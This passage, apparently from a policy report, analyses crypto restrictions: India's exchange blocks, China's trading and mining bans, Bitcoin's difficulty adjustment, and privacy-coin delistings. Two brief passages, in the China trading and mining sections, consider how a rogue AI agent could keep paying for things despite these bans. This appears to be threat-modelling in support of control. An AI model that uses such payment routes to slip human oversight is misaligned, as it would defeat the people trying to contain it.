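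Gautam and Sharma also estimated that rupee trading on Binance's peer-to-peer market fell by 5% after the blocks and then rose to almost five times its earlier level. They had no direct figures for those months, so they counted each advertiser's new trades and multiplied that number by the midpoint of the smallest and largest trade the advertiser offered. For May to October 2023, this method gave a total 6.7 times Binance's actual volume, so they divided all their estimates by 6.7. That correction would be wrong if traders began making smaller or larger trades after the blocks.

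Rising cryptocurrency prices in early 2024 must also explain part of the increase. Still, unless the estimate is very wrong, the blocks did not cut Indians off from Binance.

The blocks put more effective pressure on the companies. KuCoin registered with India's Financial Intelligence Unit, which collects reports of suspicious transactions, in March 2024 after paying a penalty of about 3.5 million rupees. The agency fined Binance 188 million rupees that June, and Binance announced its registration in August. Registration subjected both companies to India's rules against money laundering, but more than 90% of Indian trading was still offshore in late 2025, according to the CoinDCX-backed report.

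## China's ban on cryptocurrency trading

China controls its banks and its internet much more tightly than Nigeria or India, and its restrictions on cryptocurrency went further. In 2013, it barred financial institutions from bitcoin business. In 2017, it closed domestic exchanges and banned initial coin offerings, in which a project raises money by selling new tokens. People in China could still trade on foreign exchanges or with each other. In September 2021, the central bank and nine other authorities published a notice aimed at this remaining trade, and they replaced that notice in February 2026.

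### What the 2021 notice prohibited

The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* classifies several activities as illegal, including exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, swapping one coin for another, providing prices or information for trades, selling new tokens to raise funds, and trading derivatives. It names Tether alongside Bitcoin and Ethereum, so it covered stablecoins from the start.

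Foreign exchanges also break the rules if they serve people in China over the internet. China can't easily punish a company that has no office there, so under the notice, the people who help it are liable. These include the exchange's employees in China and anyone who provides it with advertising, payment or technical services and knows, or should know, what the exchange does.

The notice's rules are milder for people who trade for themselves. If an investment violates "public order and good morals", the transaction is void and the investor bears the loss. Someone who pays for tokens that never arrive may therefore have no contract to enforce. The authorities can also penalise traders suspected of disrupting financial markets, but the notice sets no general punishment for buying cryptocurrency.

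The notice also doesn't prohibit possession. The Library of Congress' *China* (2021) summarises it as declaring all cryptocurrency transactions illegal, and Shin interpreted it as covering ownership too. But a court in Xiamen, citing judgments of the Supreme People's Court, wrote in 2023 that tokens held in China were still lawful property. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Continued Outsized Role in the Cryptocurrency Industry* also quotes the court as saying that trades are not administratively illegal unless they involve illegal financial activities. The court's reading fits the notice's text better. China bans all cryptocurrency services but allows possession, and private trading is legally risky.

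The 2021 ban also had more signatories than the 2017 rules. The Library of Congress notes that the new signatories included the police ministry, the foreign exchange regulator, the top prosecutor's office and the Supreme People's Court.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

On 28 November 2025, the People's Bank of China met twelve other authorities to discuss cryptocurrency. According to the bank's *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading*, officials claimed "notable results" since 2021 but acknowledged that speculation had recently picked up again. They also said that stablecoins are a type of virtual currency and can't yet meet identity-check requirements. This mostly confirmed the existing rule.

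The notice of 6 February 2026, known as Notice No. 42, repealed the 2021 notice but kept most of its content. It also told provinces to keep shutting down mining, as a separate notice from 2021 already required. According to *Key Takeaways from Notice No.42* (Liao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by the law firm Han Kun, the main changes concern activity abroad. Some Chinese developers had avoided the ban on token sales by setting up foreign companies to issue the tokens. Now neither a Chinese entity nor a foreign company it controls may issue virtual currency abroad without approval. Liao and colleagues expect regulators to interpret "control" broadly and think the rule may cover tokens given away to employees.

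The new notice also forbids anyone, Chinese or foreign, to issue a yuan-pegged stablecoin outside China without approval, according to a translation in MEXC's *Multiple ministries issued a notice on further preventing and handling risks* (2026). China can't stop a foreign company from creating such a coin, but it can threaten the company's Chinese business and partners.

Tokenised assets are tokens that represent ownership of, or income from, something like a bond or a building. Tokenising assets inside China is illegal except on approved financial infrastructure, and issuing tokens abroad that are backed by Chinese assets requires approval or registration with regulators. Crypto Valley Journal's *China bans yuan stablecoins and RWA tokenization in new crypto regulation* describes this rule as a ban, whereas the law firm Fangda Partners says it allows such tokens for the first time.

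A small change of wording in the 2026 notice may matter more for ordinary payments. The 2021 notice made it illegal for foreign exchanges to serve residents at all, but the 2026 notice bars foreigners only from "illegally" providing services. Liao and colleagues' preliminary view is that this might leave room for foreign payment companies that use stablecoins to settle cross-border trade.

Two later measures target crimes that involve cryptocurrency. In October 2026, the Communist Party called for tougher action against officials who take bribes in cryptocurrency, but added no new trading ban, according to ChinaTechNews' *China calls for tougher crackdown on crypto bribes, corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China's Cross-Border Gambling Rule Covers Crypto Transfers, Financing* (2026) reports that a State Council rule on cross-border gambling, effective 1 January 2027, covers related cryptocurrency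 transfers.

### How people kept trading

Binance and Huobi stopped registering Chinese users after the 2021 notice, according to Crypto Valley Journal. In 2024, however, the Jamestown Foundation reported that Binance and another large exchange, OKX, were still serving people in China. Both reports could be true if the exchanges kept old customers or failed to recognise new ones. Customers reached blocked sites through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise where a connection comes from.

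Traders in China bought stablecoins from dealers, paying in yuan through the payment apps Alipay and WeChat Pay, and then traded the stablecoins for other coins. Indian exchanges adopted the same peer-to-peer method when banks stopped serving them.

China normally limits each person to buying $50,000 of foreign currency a year, and over-the-counter brokers serve people who want to move more than that abroad. A broker can take yuan inside China and send USDT to the customer's wallet, and the customer can sell it for dollars elsewhere. No bank sees a foreign exchange transaction, because the yuan stay in China and only the tokens cross the border.

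Some Chinese suppliers and customers ask to settle invoices in stablecoins, a use unrelated to investment, according to International Business Times' *China's Crypto Ban Pushed $104 Billion in Stablecoin Payments Outside Regulated Firms* (2026). No licensed Chinese company can check these payments, so a foreign business that receives one must find out for itself who sent it.

### Frozen accounts, prosecutions and closed platforms

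Buying tokens with yuan still requires a bank or payment app, which gives the state a way to intervene. In 2021, the People's Bank of China summoned five banks and Alipay to discuss their services for cryptocurrency trading, according to its announcement *The PBC had a regulatory talk with banks and payment institutions*. The notice issued later that year barred banks and payment companies from handling such trades and required them to report any they found.

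Banks' attempts to spot token purchases can be clumsy. Protos' *Chinese banks freeze accounts over crypto memos* reports that China Construction Bank froze the accounts of two customers after one sent the other 250 yuan (about $35) with the note "Dogecoin this week". Dozens of people have described similar freezes on social media. To regain access, they reportedly had to prove they hadn't bought cryptocurrency and then wait weeks. These reports come from users and don't show how common the freezes are, but a filter that searches payment notes for certain words will mostly catch people who weren't trying to hide anything.

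Professional dealers face a greater danger because they can't be sure where a customer's yuan came from. If it came from a fraud, the police may freeze the account that received it. Because Chinese bank and payment accounts are tied to real names, a freeze can leave the account's owner unable to pay rent or buy groceries. The 2021 notice links cryptocurrency enforcement to a national campaign against crimes involving bank cards and SIM cards.

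Brokers who turn yuan into USDT, and USDT into dollars, can go to prison because prosecutors may treat this as running an unlicensed foreign exchange business. Chinese police said in January 2024 that they had investigated more than 800 suspected cryptocurrency cases and shut down five underground banks, the Jamestown Foundation reports. In 2024, China prosecuted 3,032 people over money laundering that involved cryptocurrency, according to Reuters reporting in Insurance Journal (2026). We can't tell from these numbers how likely a broker is to be caught, because we don't know how many brokers there are.

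The state has also made it hard for exchanges to find new customers. Internet companies may not host or advertise cryptocurrency businesses, and regulators can order websites and apps to close. Companies can't register names containing "cryptocurrency" or, since the 2026 notice, "stablecoin". These rules should work better against an exchange that needs millions of customers than against a broker who finds clients by word of mouth.

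### How much trade remains

Most estimates come from Chainalysis, which put China's cryptocurrency activity at $86.4 billion between July 2022 and June 2023, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Its estimate for the year to June 2026 was $176.3 billion, which the Korea Times' *Korea's $449 bil. crypto economy leads in East Asia* (2026) reports alongside figures for China's neighbours. The last column divides each total by approximate population.

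| Place | Estimated activity, July 2025 to June 2026 | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $449.1 billion | $8,700 |
| Japan | $228.3 billion | $1,900 |
| Hong Kong | $192.2 billion | $26,000 |
| Mainland China | $176.3 billion | $125 |
| Taiwan | $140.4 billion | $6,000 |

Transfers between personal wallets make up most of China's total. Chainalysis found that self-hosted wallets it attributed to China moved $104.1 billion in stablecoins in 18.1 million transfers, International Business Times reports. The average transfer was about $5,750, which suggests small businesses and wealthier individuals more than large institutions, though the total could still include a few huge payments. These wallets held $3.1 billion at a time, so each dollar changed hands about every eleven days on average, and Chainalysis counted it again each time.

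The apparent doubling since 2023 may reflect a change in what Chainalysis counts. The $104.1 billion is 59% of China's 2026 total, which matches the peer-to-peer share in The Korea Times. If Chainalysis left peer-to-peer transfers out of its earlier estimate, the comparable figure for 2026 would be about $72 billion, and activity on exchanges and other services would have fallen by 16%. Chainalysis introduced a new methodology for its country rankings in 2026, according to The Block's *Crypto economy fell just 1.6% in 12 months* (2026).

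Outsiders can't fully check how Chainalysis decides that a wallet is Chinese, and people who use VPNs may appear to be in other countries. When Reuters asked about Chainalysis' method for a separate report on Chinese-language money launderers, the company declined to give details and pointed to its website, which mentions machine learning and forensic experts, according to Insurance Journal. The number of Chinese wallets sending stablecoins to each other reportedly grew 43-fold between early 2024 and mid-2026. Some of that growth could reflect better detection, and one person can own many wallets.

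Blockchain data also leave out most trading inside exchanges. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2023 that users in China had traded $90 billion on Binance in one month, more than Chainalysis had estimated for the whole country in a year. The Journal's figure included futures, which are contracts on a coin's future price. Their value can be much larger than the money a trader puts down. The newspaper also reported that Binance had more than 900,000 active users in China. Binance replied that its website was blocked there.

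The price of USDT in yuan could help show how much the ban hinders buyers. If dealers charged 10% more than the official dollar rate, the ban would probably be making tokens scarce or risky to sell. A premium near zero would suggest that dealers could supply tokens easily. But the price also rises when more people want to move money abroad, so a large premium wouldn't prove that enforcement was working.

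### Did the ban fail?

The right test of the ban is how much less people in China trade than they would if trading were legal. Critics instead take the huge sums that still move as proof that the ban failed, and the Jamestown Foundation writes that such bans "were never likely to work". This criticism assumes that a successful ban would end all trading, a standard that hardly any ban on a popular product could meet.

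Comparing China with its neighbours gives a rough estimate of the ban's effect. Measured cryptocurrency activity per person is about fifteen times higher in Japan than in China, though Japan's income per person is only about two and a half times higher. If people in China used cryptocurrency at Japan's rate relative to income, the total would be around $1 trillion a year instead of $176 billion. Using South Korea or Taiwan for the comparison would make that total much higher. On this crude comparison, measured activity in China is at least 80% lower than it would be without the ban.

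That estimate could easily be too high. Chainalysis may attribute many Chinese traders to other countries, and some of Hong Kong's trade may come from mainland customers. Demand for cryptocurrency also differs between countries, as the gap between Japan and South Korea shows.

The ban removed domestic exchanges, as its defenders say, and this matters because an exchange with an app and a bank account makes trading easy for beginners. Around 2016, Chinese exchanges reported most of the world's bitcoin trading, although they inflated the figures by charging no fees. Defenders also say that the ban ended mass retail trading, but crediting the 2021 notice with a fall in trading would require separating its effect from those of the 2017 exchange closures and the 2022 collapse in cryptocurrency prices.

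Recent evidence fits less well with the claim about retail trading. In June 2025, an investment platform called Xinkangjia DGCX collapsed after promising returns of 2% a day. About 2 million investors lost 13 billion yuan ($1.9 billion), and the fraudsters had used the stablecoin USDT for deposits and withdrawals, according to Crypto Valley Journal. Some victims may have handed yuan to a recruiter who bought the tokens for them, but the fraud still reached this many people almost four years into the ban. By February 2026, the authorities had frozen about 120 million yuan, less than 1% of the losses.

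The ban has probably kept cryptocurrency use in China much lower than it would have been, but it hasn't kept ordinary people away from stablecoins. It's less clear whether the ban also caused the growth in peer-to-peer transfers, because domestic peer-to-peer transfers roughly quadrupled worldwide in the year to June 2026, according to The Block, including in countries where exchanges are legal. The headline in International Business Times attributes the whole $104.1 billion to the ban, which assumes that all of this money would otherwise have gone through regulated companies. The article also contrasts China with Hong Kong, where licensed companies brought in a net $17.4 billion, but that figure subtracts withdrawals from deposits, so it can't be compared with a total that counts every transfer.

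### What another government could copy

Closing domestic exchanges is the easiest part of China's ban for other countries to copy. Exchanges need offices, staff and banks, so most governments can shut them down. Nigeria and India cut their exchanges off from banks without a law against cryptocurrency. Stopping private trades is harder, and China had several advantages in trying to do it.

China's capital controls make it difficult to send dollars to a foreign exchange, which pushes buyers towards local dealers whom the police can reach. But the controls also give people a reason to buy USDT, since anyone who has used up the $50,000 allowance needs another way to move money out. A country without such controls would have less of this demand, but to enforce a similar ban it would also have to stop its residents from wiring money to exchanges abroad.

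China requires real-name bank accounts, and banks in most other countries must also check their customers' identities. China differs more in how readily its banks freeze accounts and how little customers can do about it. Another government could order the same freezes, but it would face many more complaints and lawsuits from people who had done nothing wrong.

Internet filtering probably deters beginners most. An exchange that can't advertise or appear in app stores loses curious newcomers, while committed traders use a VPN. India has no censorship system comparable to China's, yet its website blocks still affected trade, although rupee trading on Binance's peer-to-peer market seems to have grown afterwards.

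The courts may be the largest difference. India's Supreme Court struck down the central bank's restriction because the bank had no evidence of harm to the institutions it regulated. China's Supreme People's Court helped issue the 2021 notice and agreed to the 2026 one before it was published. A government whose courts can overturn a ban would have to prove that the threat justified it, both at the start and for as long as the ban lasted.

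Even with all these powers, China mainly controls the exchange of tokens for yuan. A rogue AI agent that already held USDT could pay a willing supplier in China without buying any yuan. The supplier would take most of the risk, because it would have to sell the tokens to a dealer and might lose its bank account.

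## China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Mining looked much easier to ban than trading, which requires only a phone. A large mine is a warehouse of machines that run day and night, and its electricity supplier knows where it is. Miners can't operate without electricity, and they gather where it is cheapest. It makes up more than 80% of their cash operating costs, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*.

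Before 2021, many of those places were in China. *The Looming Threat of China* (2018) cites a finding that the electricity to mine a bitcoin cost two thirds as much there as in the United States. In early 2018, China's central bank told local regulators to scale mining down through rules on power, land, taxes and pollution, but the industry survived. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that China still had about 75% of Bitcoin's hash rate before the 2021 ban. With that share, China was better placed than any other country to try to stop Bitcoin payments by closing mines.

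### The orders of 2021

The Block's *It hasn't been this easy to mine bitcoin since January 2020* (2021) dates the start of the crackdown to 21 May 2021. Provincial governments took most of the early action. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Records Largest Drop in History, Price Jumps* reports that by the start of July, local authorities in Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Qinghai and Sichuan had announced plans to shut some or all of their mines.

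The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, later set out detailed national rules in a notice on mining issued with the central bank and nine other authorities, as China Justice Observer reports. The NDRC published the notice, dated 3 September, on 24 September, the same month as the notice against trading. It banned new mines and called for the "orderly exit" of existing ones. Local governments had a reason to comply, because the NDRC would consider the ban on new mines when assessing their energy-saving performance, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

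The ban's official aim was to save energy and cut carbon emissions, not to stop payments. Estecahandy's *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) notes that coal prices were rising sharply and that China was tightening its control over electronic payments, so the government may have had other motives too.

In November 2021, the NDRC announced another campaign against industrial-scale mining and the state-owned organisations involved in it, according to CGTN's *China to further rectify virtual currency mining activities* (2021). This suggests the first closures had missed some large mines. In January 2022, the NDRC added mining to its list of obsolete industries, according to China Banking News.

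### How Bitcoin adjusts when miners leave

Miners compete by guessing. Each guess has the same tiny chance of producing a valid block, set by a number called the difficulty, *D*. A block takes *D* × 2³² guesses on average, so if all miners together make *H* guesses per second, the average time between blocks is *D* × 2³²/*H* seconds. When miners leave, *H* falls and blocks take longer to produce.

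Bitcoin's software corrects this every 2,016 blocks, which take two weeks at the intended speed of one block every ten minutes, as Cook (2026), in *Bitcoin mining difficulty*, explains. It uses this rule:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (two weeks / time taken by the last 2,016 blocks)

According to Todd, in *What attack does the difficulty drop rate limiter prevent?*, a single adjustment can't cut Bitcoin's mining difficulty to less than a quarter of its old value or raise it to more than four times that value.

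Suppose half the hash rate leaves just after an adjustment. Blocks then take 20 minutes on average, so the next 2,016 blocks take four weeks instead of two. The software halves the difficulty, and blocks return to ten minutes even though half the machines are still off. If the miners leave in the middle of a period, the first adjustment includes some blocks mined before they left, so the full correction takes a second adjustment.

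The adjustment also increases the output of miners who keep operating. Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* that the number of new coins per block doesn't depend on how many machines are mining. Once the difficulty has halved, each remaining machine mines twice as many coins for the same electricity. This gives miners elsewhere a reason to buy the idle machines and switch them back on. Ibañez and colleagues therefore expect the hash rate to recover fully after a ban unless the ban permanently lowers bitcoin's price.

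### A few weeks of slower payments

Nobody can count mining machines, so analysts calculate the hash rate from the difficulty and how quickly blocks are found. They usually give it in exahashes per second (EH/s), each a billion billion guesses per second. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the low point at 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021, about 70% below the level it treats as close to normal before the ban. Ju and colleagues, using different data, measured a fall of 51% from the mid-May peak. Much of the gap between the two figures may be due to chance, because only about 144 blocks are found each day, so single-day estimates vary widely.

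On 3 July, the software cut the difficulty by 27.94%, the largest cut in Bitcoin's history, according to ForkLog's *Bitcoin mining difficulty falls by almost 28%* (2021). In the period before the cut, blocks had taken an average of 13.9 minutes, according to The Block's *Bitcoin network undergoes largest difficulty drop ever by nearly 28%*. One block took 129 minutes, the longest wait since 2011. With blocks averaging 13.9 minutes, there is about a one in six chance of a gap that long somewhere in 2,016 blocks.

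A bitcoin payment at the time would have taken about four minutes longer than usual to enter a block. The network also had room for about 28% fewer transactions, which should have pushed fees up. But FXStreet's *Bitcoin mining difficulty records steepest plunge in history, dropping 28%* (2021) reported that fees fell around the time of the difficulty cut, probably because fewer people wanted to make transactions after bitcoin's price dropped that spring.

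The next adjustment, two weeks later, was a smaller cut. By early September, the hash rate had risen by as much as 55% from early July, according to Fortune's *That Bitcoin ‘hash crash’ that happened when China cracked down on mining?* (2021). It was almost back to its old level by 21 December and set a record in February 2022. The hash rate therefore took about six months to recover, but blocks returned to roughly normal speed within weeks.

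### Where the miners went

Cambridge estimates each country's hash rate from the locations that miners' computers report to several large mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing power and split the rewards. The table gives these estimates in EH/s, some of them calculated from the country shares Cambridge published.

| Country | August 2021 | January 2022 | Share in January 2022 |
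|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42.7 | 71.0 | 37.8% |
| China | About 0 | 39.6 | 21.1% |
| Kazakhstan | 21.9 | 24.8 | 13.2% |
| Canada | 11.5 | 12.2 | 6.5% |
| Russia | 13.6 | 8.7 | 4.7% |

The United States gained the most, and its miners clustered in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky. China's ban caused only part of this growth. American hash rate had already risen by about two thirds between January and June 2021, when few Chinese machines could have arrived. The American share also rose automatically when Chinese machines dropped out of the world total.

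Kazakhstan was close and had cheap electricity. Trucks carried machines across the border from China, and a busy trade in used equipment developed, according to Estecahandy. Ibañez and colleagues cite a 7.4% rise in Kazakhstan's electricity consumption in the nine months after the ban, which strained the grid and contributed to power cuts for households and businesses. The government raised taxes on miners and began closing unregistered mines.

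Miners and investors in China lost money too. An idle machine cost its owner about 170 yuan ($26.70) a day in lost profit, according to one estimate in South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*. After losing hash rate, the Chinese pool Poolin suspended payouts on tokens it had sold that entitled holders to a share of mining income, according to Hashrate Index's *The Hashrace Begins*.

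The ban may also have made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse, according to research cited by Cambridge. A mining ban's effect on emissions depends on which sources of electricity miners give up and which they use instead. Ibañez and colleagues modelled this for 2024, assuming that displaced miners would spread across other countries in proportion to existing hash rates. In their model, closing the Bitcoin mines in coal-heavy Xinjiang would cut emissions by 3.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but closing those in Sichuan, which has plenty of hydropower, would add 1.7 million. A ban across the whole European Union would add about 523,000 tonnes.

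These results depend heavily on assumptions about where miners go. Sang and colleagues' earlier model of a Chinese ban predicted that emissions would fall by 0.2% if miners spread out proportionally and rise by 4.4% if they moved wherever mining was most profitable.

### The return of hidden mining

Cambridge's data show Chinese mining falling to almost nothing in July and August 2021, then jumping to 30.47 EH/s, or 22% of the world total, in September. Miners could hardly have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. Cambridge thinks it more likely that many never stopped mining and used VPNs to appear to be abroad until they felt safe. Its map also shows mining in Germany and Ireland, where Cambridge knows of no significant mines.

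This weakness also makes it harder to tell where miners went. China's reappearance in the data accounts for about 59% of the growth in global hash rate between August and January. If many of the Chinese machines counted in January had been running there all along, the August figures for other countries were too high, and fewer miners had moved abroad than it seemed.

The ban led miners in China to run smaller, scattered sites, some of them off the public grid, which made them harder to find. One miner told the South China Morning Post that people avoided drawing too much power in one place so that the electricity company wouldn't notice.

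Ibañez and colleagues note that Cambridge hasn't updated its map since January 2022, and CoinGeek reports that Cambridge's 2025 industry survey has no figure for China's share. The best recent estimate comes from the mining company Luxor, which put China at 14.05% of global hash rate in late 2025, behind only the United States and Russia. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) puts this at about 145 EH/s, roughly as much as the entire world had in January 2021, although newer machines need much less electricity per guess. An estimate of a hidden industry can't be accurate to two decimal places, but even half that amount would be a large industry.

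Crypto Valley Journal reported that a raid in Xinjiang in January 2026 shut down 1.3 gigawatts of mining capacity and 400,000 machines. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge study* (2025) estimates that the Bitcoin network uses 138 terawatt-hours a year. A 14% share for China would be a steady 2.2 gigawatts, so the raid may have closed around half of the country's remaining mining capacity. If it did, later estimates of China's share should fall sharply. The notice of February 2026 put the NDRC in charge of a renewed campaign against mining, according to U.Today's *China Enacts Fresh Crypto Crackdown* (2026).

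### Could several countries ban mining together?

After China's ban, much of the mining industry moved abroad or continued in secret, and the remaining machines kept processing Bitcoin payments. A ban coordinated among countries would leave miners fewer places to go, but the network would still adjust to run on the machines that remained.

The five countries in the table had 83% of the hash rate in January 2022. If all five had banned mining and every machine in them had stopped on the same day, blocks would have taken an hour on average, and the next 2,016 would have taken twelve weeks. The software could then have cut the difficulty to no less than a quarter of its previous level, so blocks would have taken 15 minutes for another three weeks. After that, they would have returned to ten minutes.

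For the first twelve weeks, the network could have handled only a sixth of its usual transactions. Fees would probably have risen sharply, and many people sending small amounts would have given up. A rogue AI agent could still have made payments by offering a high enough fee or switching to another network.

To do lasting damage, the governments would have to keep closing mines faster than the difficulty fell, including in countries that refused to join. Each round of closures would also make the next one harder. Once the difficulty had fallen to a sixth of its original level, a hidden machine would earn six times as many coins, so people would take much greater risks to keep it running.

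Lower profits can reduce mining for longer than a ban can, because they give miners everywhere a reason to stop. By late July 2026, mining difficulty was 19.9% below its November 2025 peak as miners turned their power supplies over to AI data centres, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). No ban caused this fall, and payments would continue even if the miners never returned, because the difficulty falls to match the remaining computing power.

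A smaller network would be easier to take over. Governments could run the machines they seized to gain the majority of hash rate needed to block a payment permanently. They would have to keep mining for as long as they wanted to filter transactions.

### Ethereum has no mines to close

Ethereum replaced miners with validators in September 2022, in a change known as the Merge. A validator needs a deposit of 32 ether and an ordinary computer, which uses too little electricity to stand out on a power bill.

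Many validators rent servers, so a hosting company can cut them off much as an electricity company can cut off a mine. On 2 November 2022, the German host Hetzner cut off validators on Solana, another network that uses deposits instead of mining. Validators holding almost a fifth of the deposited coins went offline. Ju and colleagues estimate that block production took about 49 days to become as widely spread as before, whereas Bitcoin took more than six months to recover from China's ban by the same measure. They attribute the difference largely to validators being able to move easily to another server, while Bitcoin miners must ship specialised machines and find cheap power. However, Hetzner's shutdown was also a much smaller shock than China's ban.

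Ju and colleagues also compare how China's ban affected Bitcoin and Ethereum. At the time, miners still ran Ethereum on graphics cards, which they could resell or use for other work. Ethereum's hash rate fell by only 26%, and its block production stayed about as widely spread as before. However, a much smaller share of Ethereum's mining was in China before the ban. The comparison covers only two networks, which differed in both hardware and location, so it can't show which difference mattered.

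The Merge added about 680 block producers to Ethereum, most of them small, but three or four large ones still made more than half of the blocks. A government could more easily give orders to those few than find thousands of ordinary computers.

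## Delisting privacy coins and banning anonymous accounts

Investigators could follow much of the money stolen from Binance because Bitcoin and Ethereum publish the address and amount of every payment. Privacy coins hide this information. Governments can't easily change how these coins work, so they have pressed exchanges to delist them (stop trading them). From July 2027, the European Union will also forbid banks and exchanges from keeping accounts that make payments anonymous.

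### How Monero and Zcash hide payments

Monero, launched in 2014, hides the recipient, sender and amount of every payment. If a worker sends her brother $200 in Monero, her wallet combines his public address with a random number to create a one-time stealth address. His wallet can recognise and spend the payment, but nobody else can link the new address to him.

To hide which coin the worker is spending, her wallet picks 15 decoy coins from other people's past payments. It produces a ring signature, which proves that the owner of one of the 16 coins approved the payment without revealing which coin is hers. The signature includes a code that would appear again if she tried to spend the same coin twice, so the network can reject the second payment.

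The wallet also replaces each amount *a* with a commitment, *C* = *aH* + *rG*, where *r* is a secret random number and *G* and *H* are fixed points on a mathematical curve. Nobody can work out *a* from *C*. The wallet chooses its random numbers so that they cancel out, which makes the commitments for the money going in add up to the same total as those for the money going out plus the fee. Every node can add the commitments and check this without learning the amounts. Another proof rules out negative amounts, which would let a sender create coins from nothing.

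*An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain* (2017) describes weaknesses in this design that exposed some early payments, and developers have since strengthened the system. TRM Labs' *Monero in 2025* describes the cryptography as intact but reports that 14–15% of the network's reachable computers behave in non-standard ways. Someone who runs many of these computers might see a payment early enough to guess where it came from, but TRM Labs did not establish that anyone was doing this.

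Zcash, launched in 2016, lets users choose between transparent payments, which are as visible as bitcoin payments, and shielded ones. Shielded payments use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a payment follows the rules without revealing the details. The owner of shielded coins can give an auditor a viewing key that reveals them. Monero has a similar key, but on its own it reveals only incoming payments.

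An exchange can therefore limit Zcash deposits to those from transparent addresses, and tracing firms can follow those coins before they enter and after they leave the shielded part of the network. With Monero, the exchange knows which customer made a deposit but can't check whether the coins were stolen. The investment firm Grayscale launched the first American exchange-traded fund for Zcash in August 2026, three months before another large exchange dropped Monero, according to Castro in *Privacy coins face diverging fortunes as KuCoin moves to drop Monero*.

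### Who delisted them, and why

In 2018, Japan's financial regulator began pressing exchanges to drop privacy coins, and South Korea later restricted them too. Several of the largest exchanges delisted privacy coins in 2024. OKX dropped Monero, Zcash and Dash, another coin with optional privacy, in January. It cited user feedback and its listing criteria, according to CoinDesk's *Privacy Tokens DASH, ZCH, XMR Take Hit* (2023). Binance dropped Monero in February, and Kraken stopped offering it in the European Economic Area that October.

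A commentary on Mondaq attributes Binance's and Kraken's decisions to the coming EU rule. Binance had another reason, because it had pleaded guilty in the United States three months earlier.

Exchanges delisted Monero more than 130 times across 2024 and 2025, according to CoinGape's *KuCoin Announces Monero (XMR) Delisting, Sets December 31 Withdrawal Deadline*. That total gives a tiny exchange the same weight as Binance, so it is a poor guide to how much trading stopped.

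In November 2026, MEXC ended Monero trading, and KuCoin announced that it would do the same on the 30th. KuCoin did not cite a legal requirement, according to Coin Insider's *KuCoin to Delist Monero, Ending Trading and Loan Support*. Both exchanges had left Russia the month before, so they may have been reducing their legal risks generally as well as preparing for the EU rule.

The Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority (VARA), one of Dubai's two relevant regulators, bans issuing "anonymity-enhanced" coins and all related activities in its rule *Prohibited Virtual Assets* (2023). The definition, quoted in CryptoNewz's *Dubai Takes a Stand Against Privacy Coins with Ban on Anonymity-Enhancing Crypto*, covers coins that prevent tracing, unless the service provider has technology to make tracing possible. That might leave room for an exchange that accepts only transparent Zcash payments, although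 CryptoNewz lists Zcash among the banned coins. Electric Coin Co., a Zcash developer, objects in *Dubai's virtual asset regulation framework raises privacy concerns* that the rule might also apply to direct trades between individuals.

The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) regulates firms in the city's financial centre, the DIFC. In 2024 it already listed privacy tokens as prohibited, even for licensed custodians that could store other unapproved coins (DFSA, 2024). Simmons & Simmons' *Changes to the DIFC Crypto Token Regulation from 12 January 2026* (2026) explains that the 2026 rule extended this prohibition to funds and derivatives, although The Defiant's *Dubai Bans Privacy Tokens on Regulated Exchanges* presents it as a new ban.

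A newer national rule came from the Philippines. In June 2026, it barred local service providers from supporting privacy coins, CoinGape reports.

### What happened to prices

Monero fell 10.5% to about $450 on the day KuCoin announced it would delist the coin, according to Castro. Prices in CoinLab's *KuCoin to delist Monero on Nov. 30, XMR drops 10.5%* (2026) show bitcoin and ether almost unchanged, so a general market fall can't explain the drop. But the same prices show Monero down 10.2% and Zcash, which KuCoin wasn't delisting, down 10.6%. Traders may have taken the announcement as bad news for every privacy coin, or other news may have affected both. The comparison gives no sign that the planned delisting hurt Monero in particular that day.

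Monero kept falling the next day, while the rest of the market rose and then fell, according to CryptoPotato's *Monero (XMR) Drops 15% Daily* (2026). The difference largely disappears over a longer period. CoinGape put Monero's 30-day loss at 25%, about the same as ether's fall during November.

Earlier delistings didn't keep the price down either. Privacy coins fell by as much as 10% when OKX announced in December 2023 that it would delist them. Yet Monero gained 141% and Zcash 895% in the year to January 2026, according to *Dubai Bans Privacy Tokens Under New DFSA Crypto Framework* (Spirkovski, 2026). Monero reached a record price at the start of 2026, almost two years after Binance delisted it. It might have risen even more if Binance's customers could still have bought it there. A coin's price can also rise even as the coin becomes harder to use, because the price mostly reflects what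 investors will pay.

### What happened to use

TRM Labs found that people made many more Monero transactions in 2024 and 2025 than in 2020 and early 2021, and concluded that delistings did not meaningfully reduce use. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because the baseline is several years older than the largest delistings. Monero also hides amounts, so outsiders can count transactions but can't add up their value. Delisting could even increase the number of transactions for a while, as customers withdraw their coins and trade them directly.

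A better comparison is the older case of ShapeShift, a service that swapped one coin for another and introduced identity checks in 2018. *Tracing Transactions Across Cryptocurrency Ledgers* (2018) gives the average number of daily swaps in the months before and after. The table adds together swaps into and out of each coin.

| Coin | Month before identity checks | Month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
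| Monero | 452 | 109 | −76% |
| Dash | 231 | 123 | −47% |
| Zcash | 233 | 159 | −32% |

Monero declined the most of the eight coins in the study. A general fall in trading would have affected Zcash too, so identity checks probably drove away Monero users in particular. The data don't show whether these users stopped trading or moved to another service.

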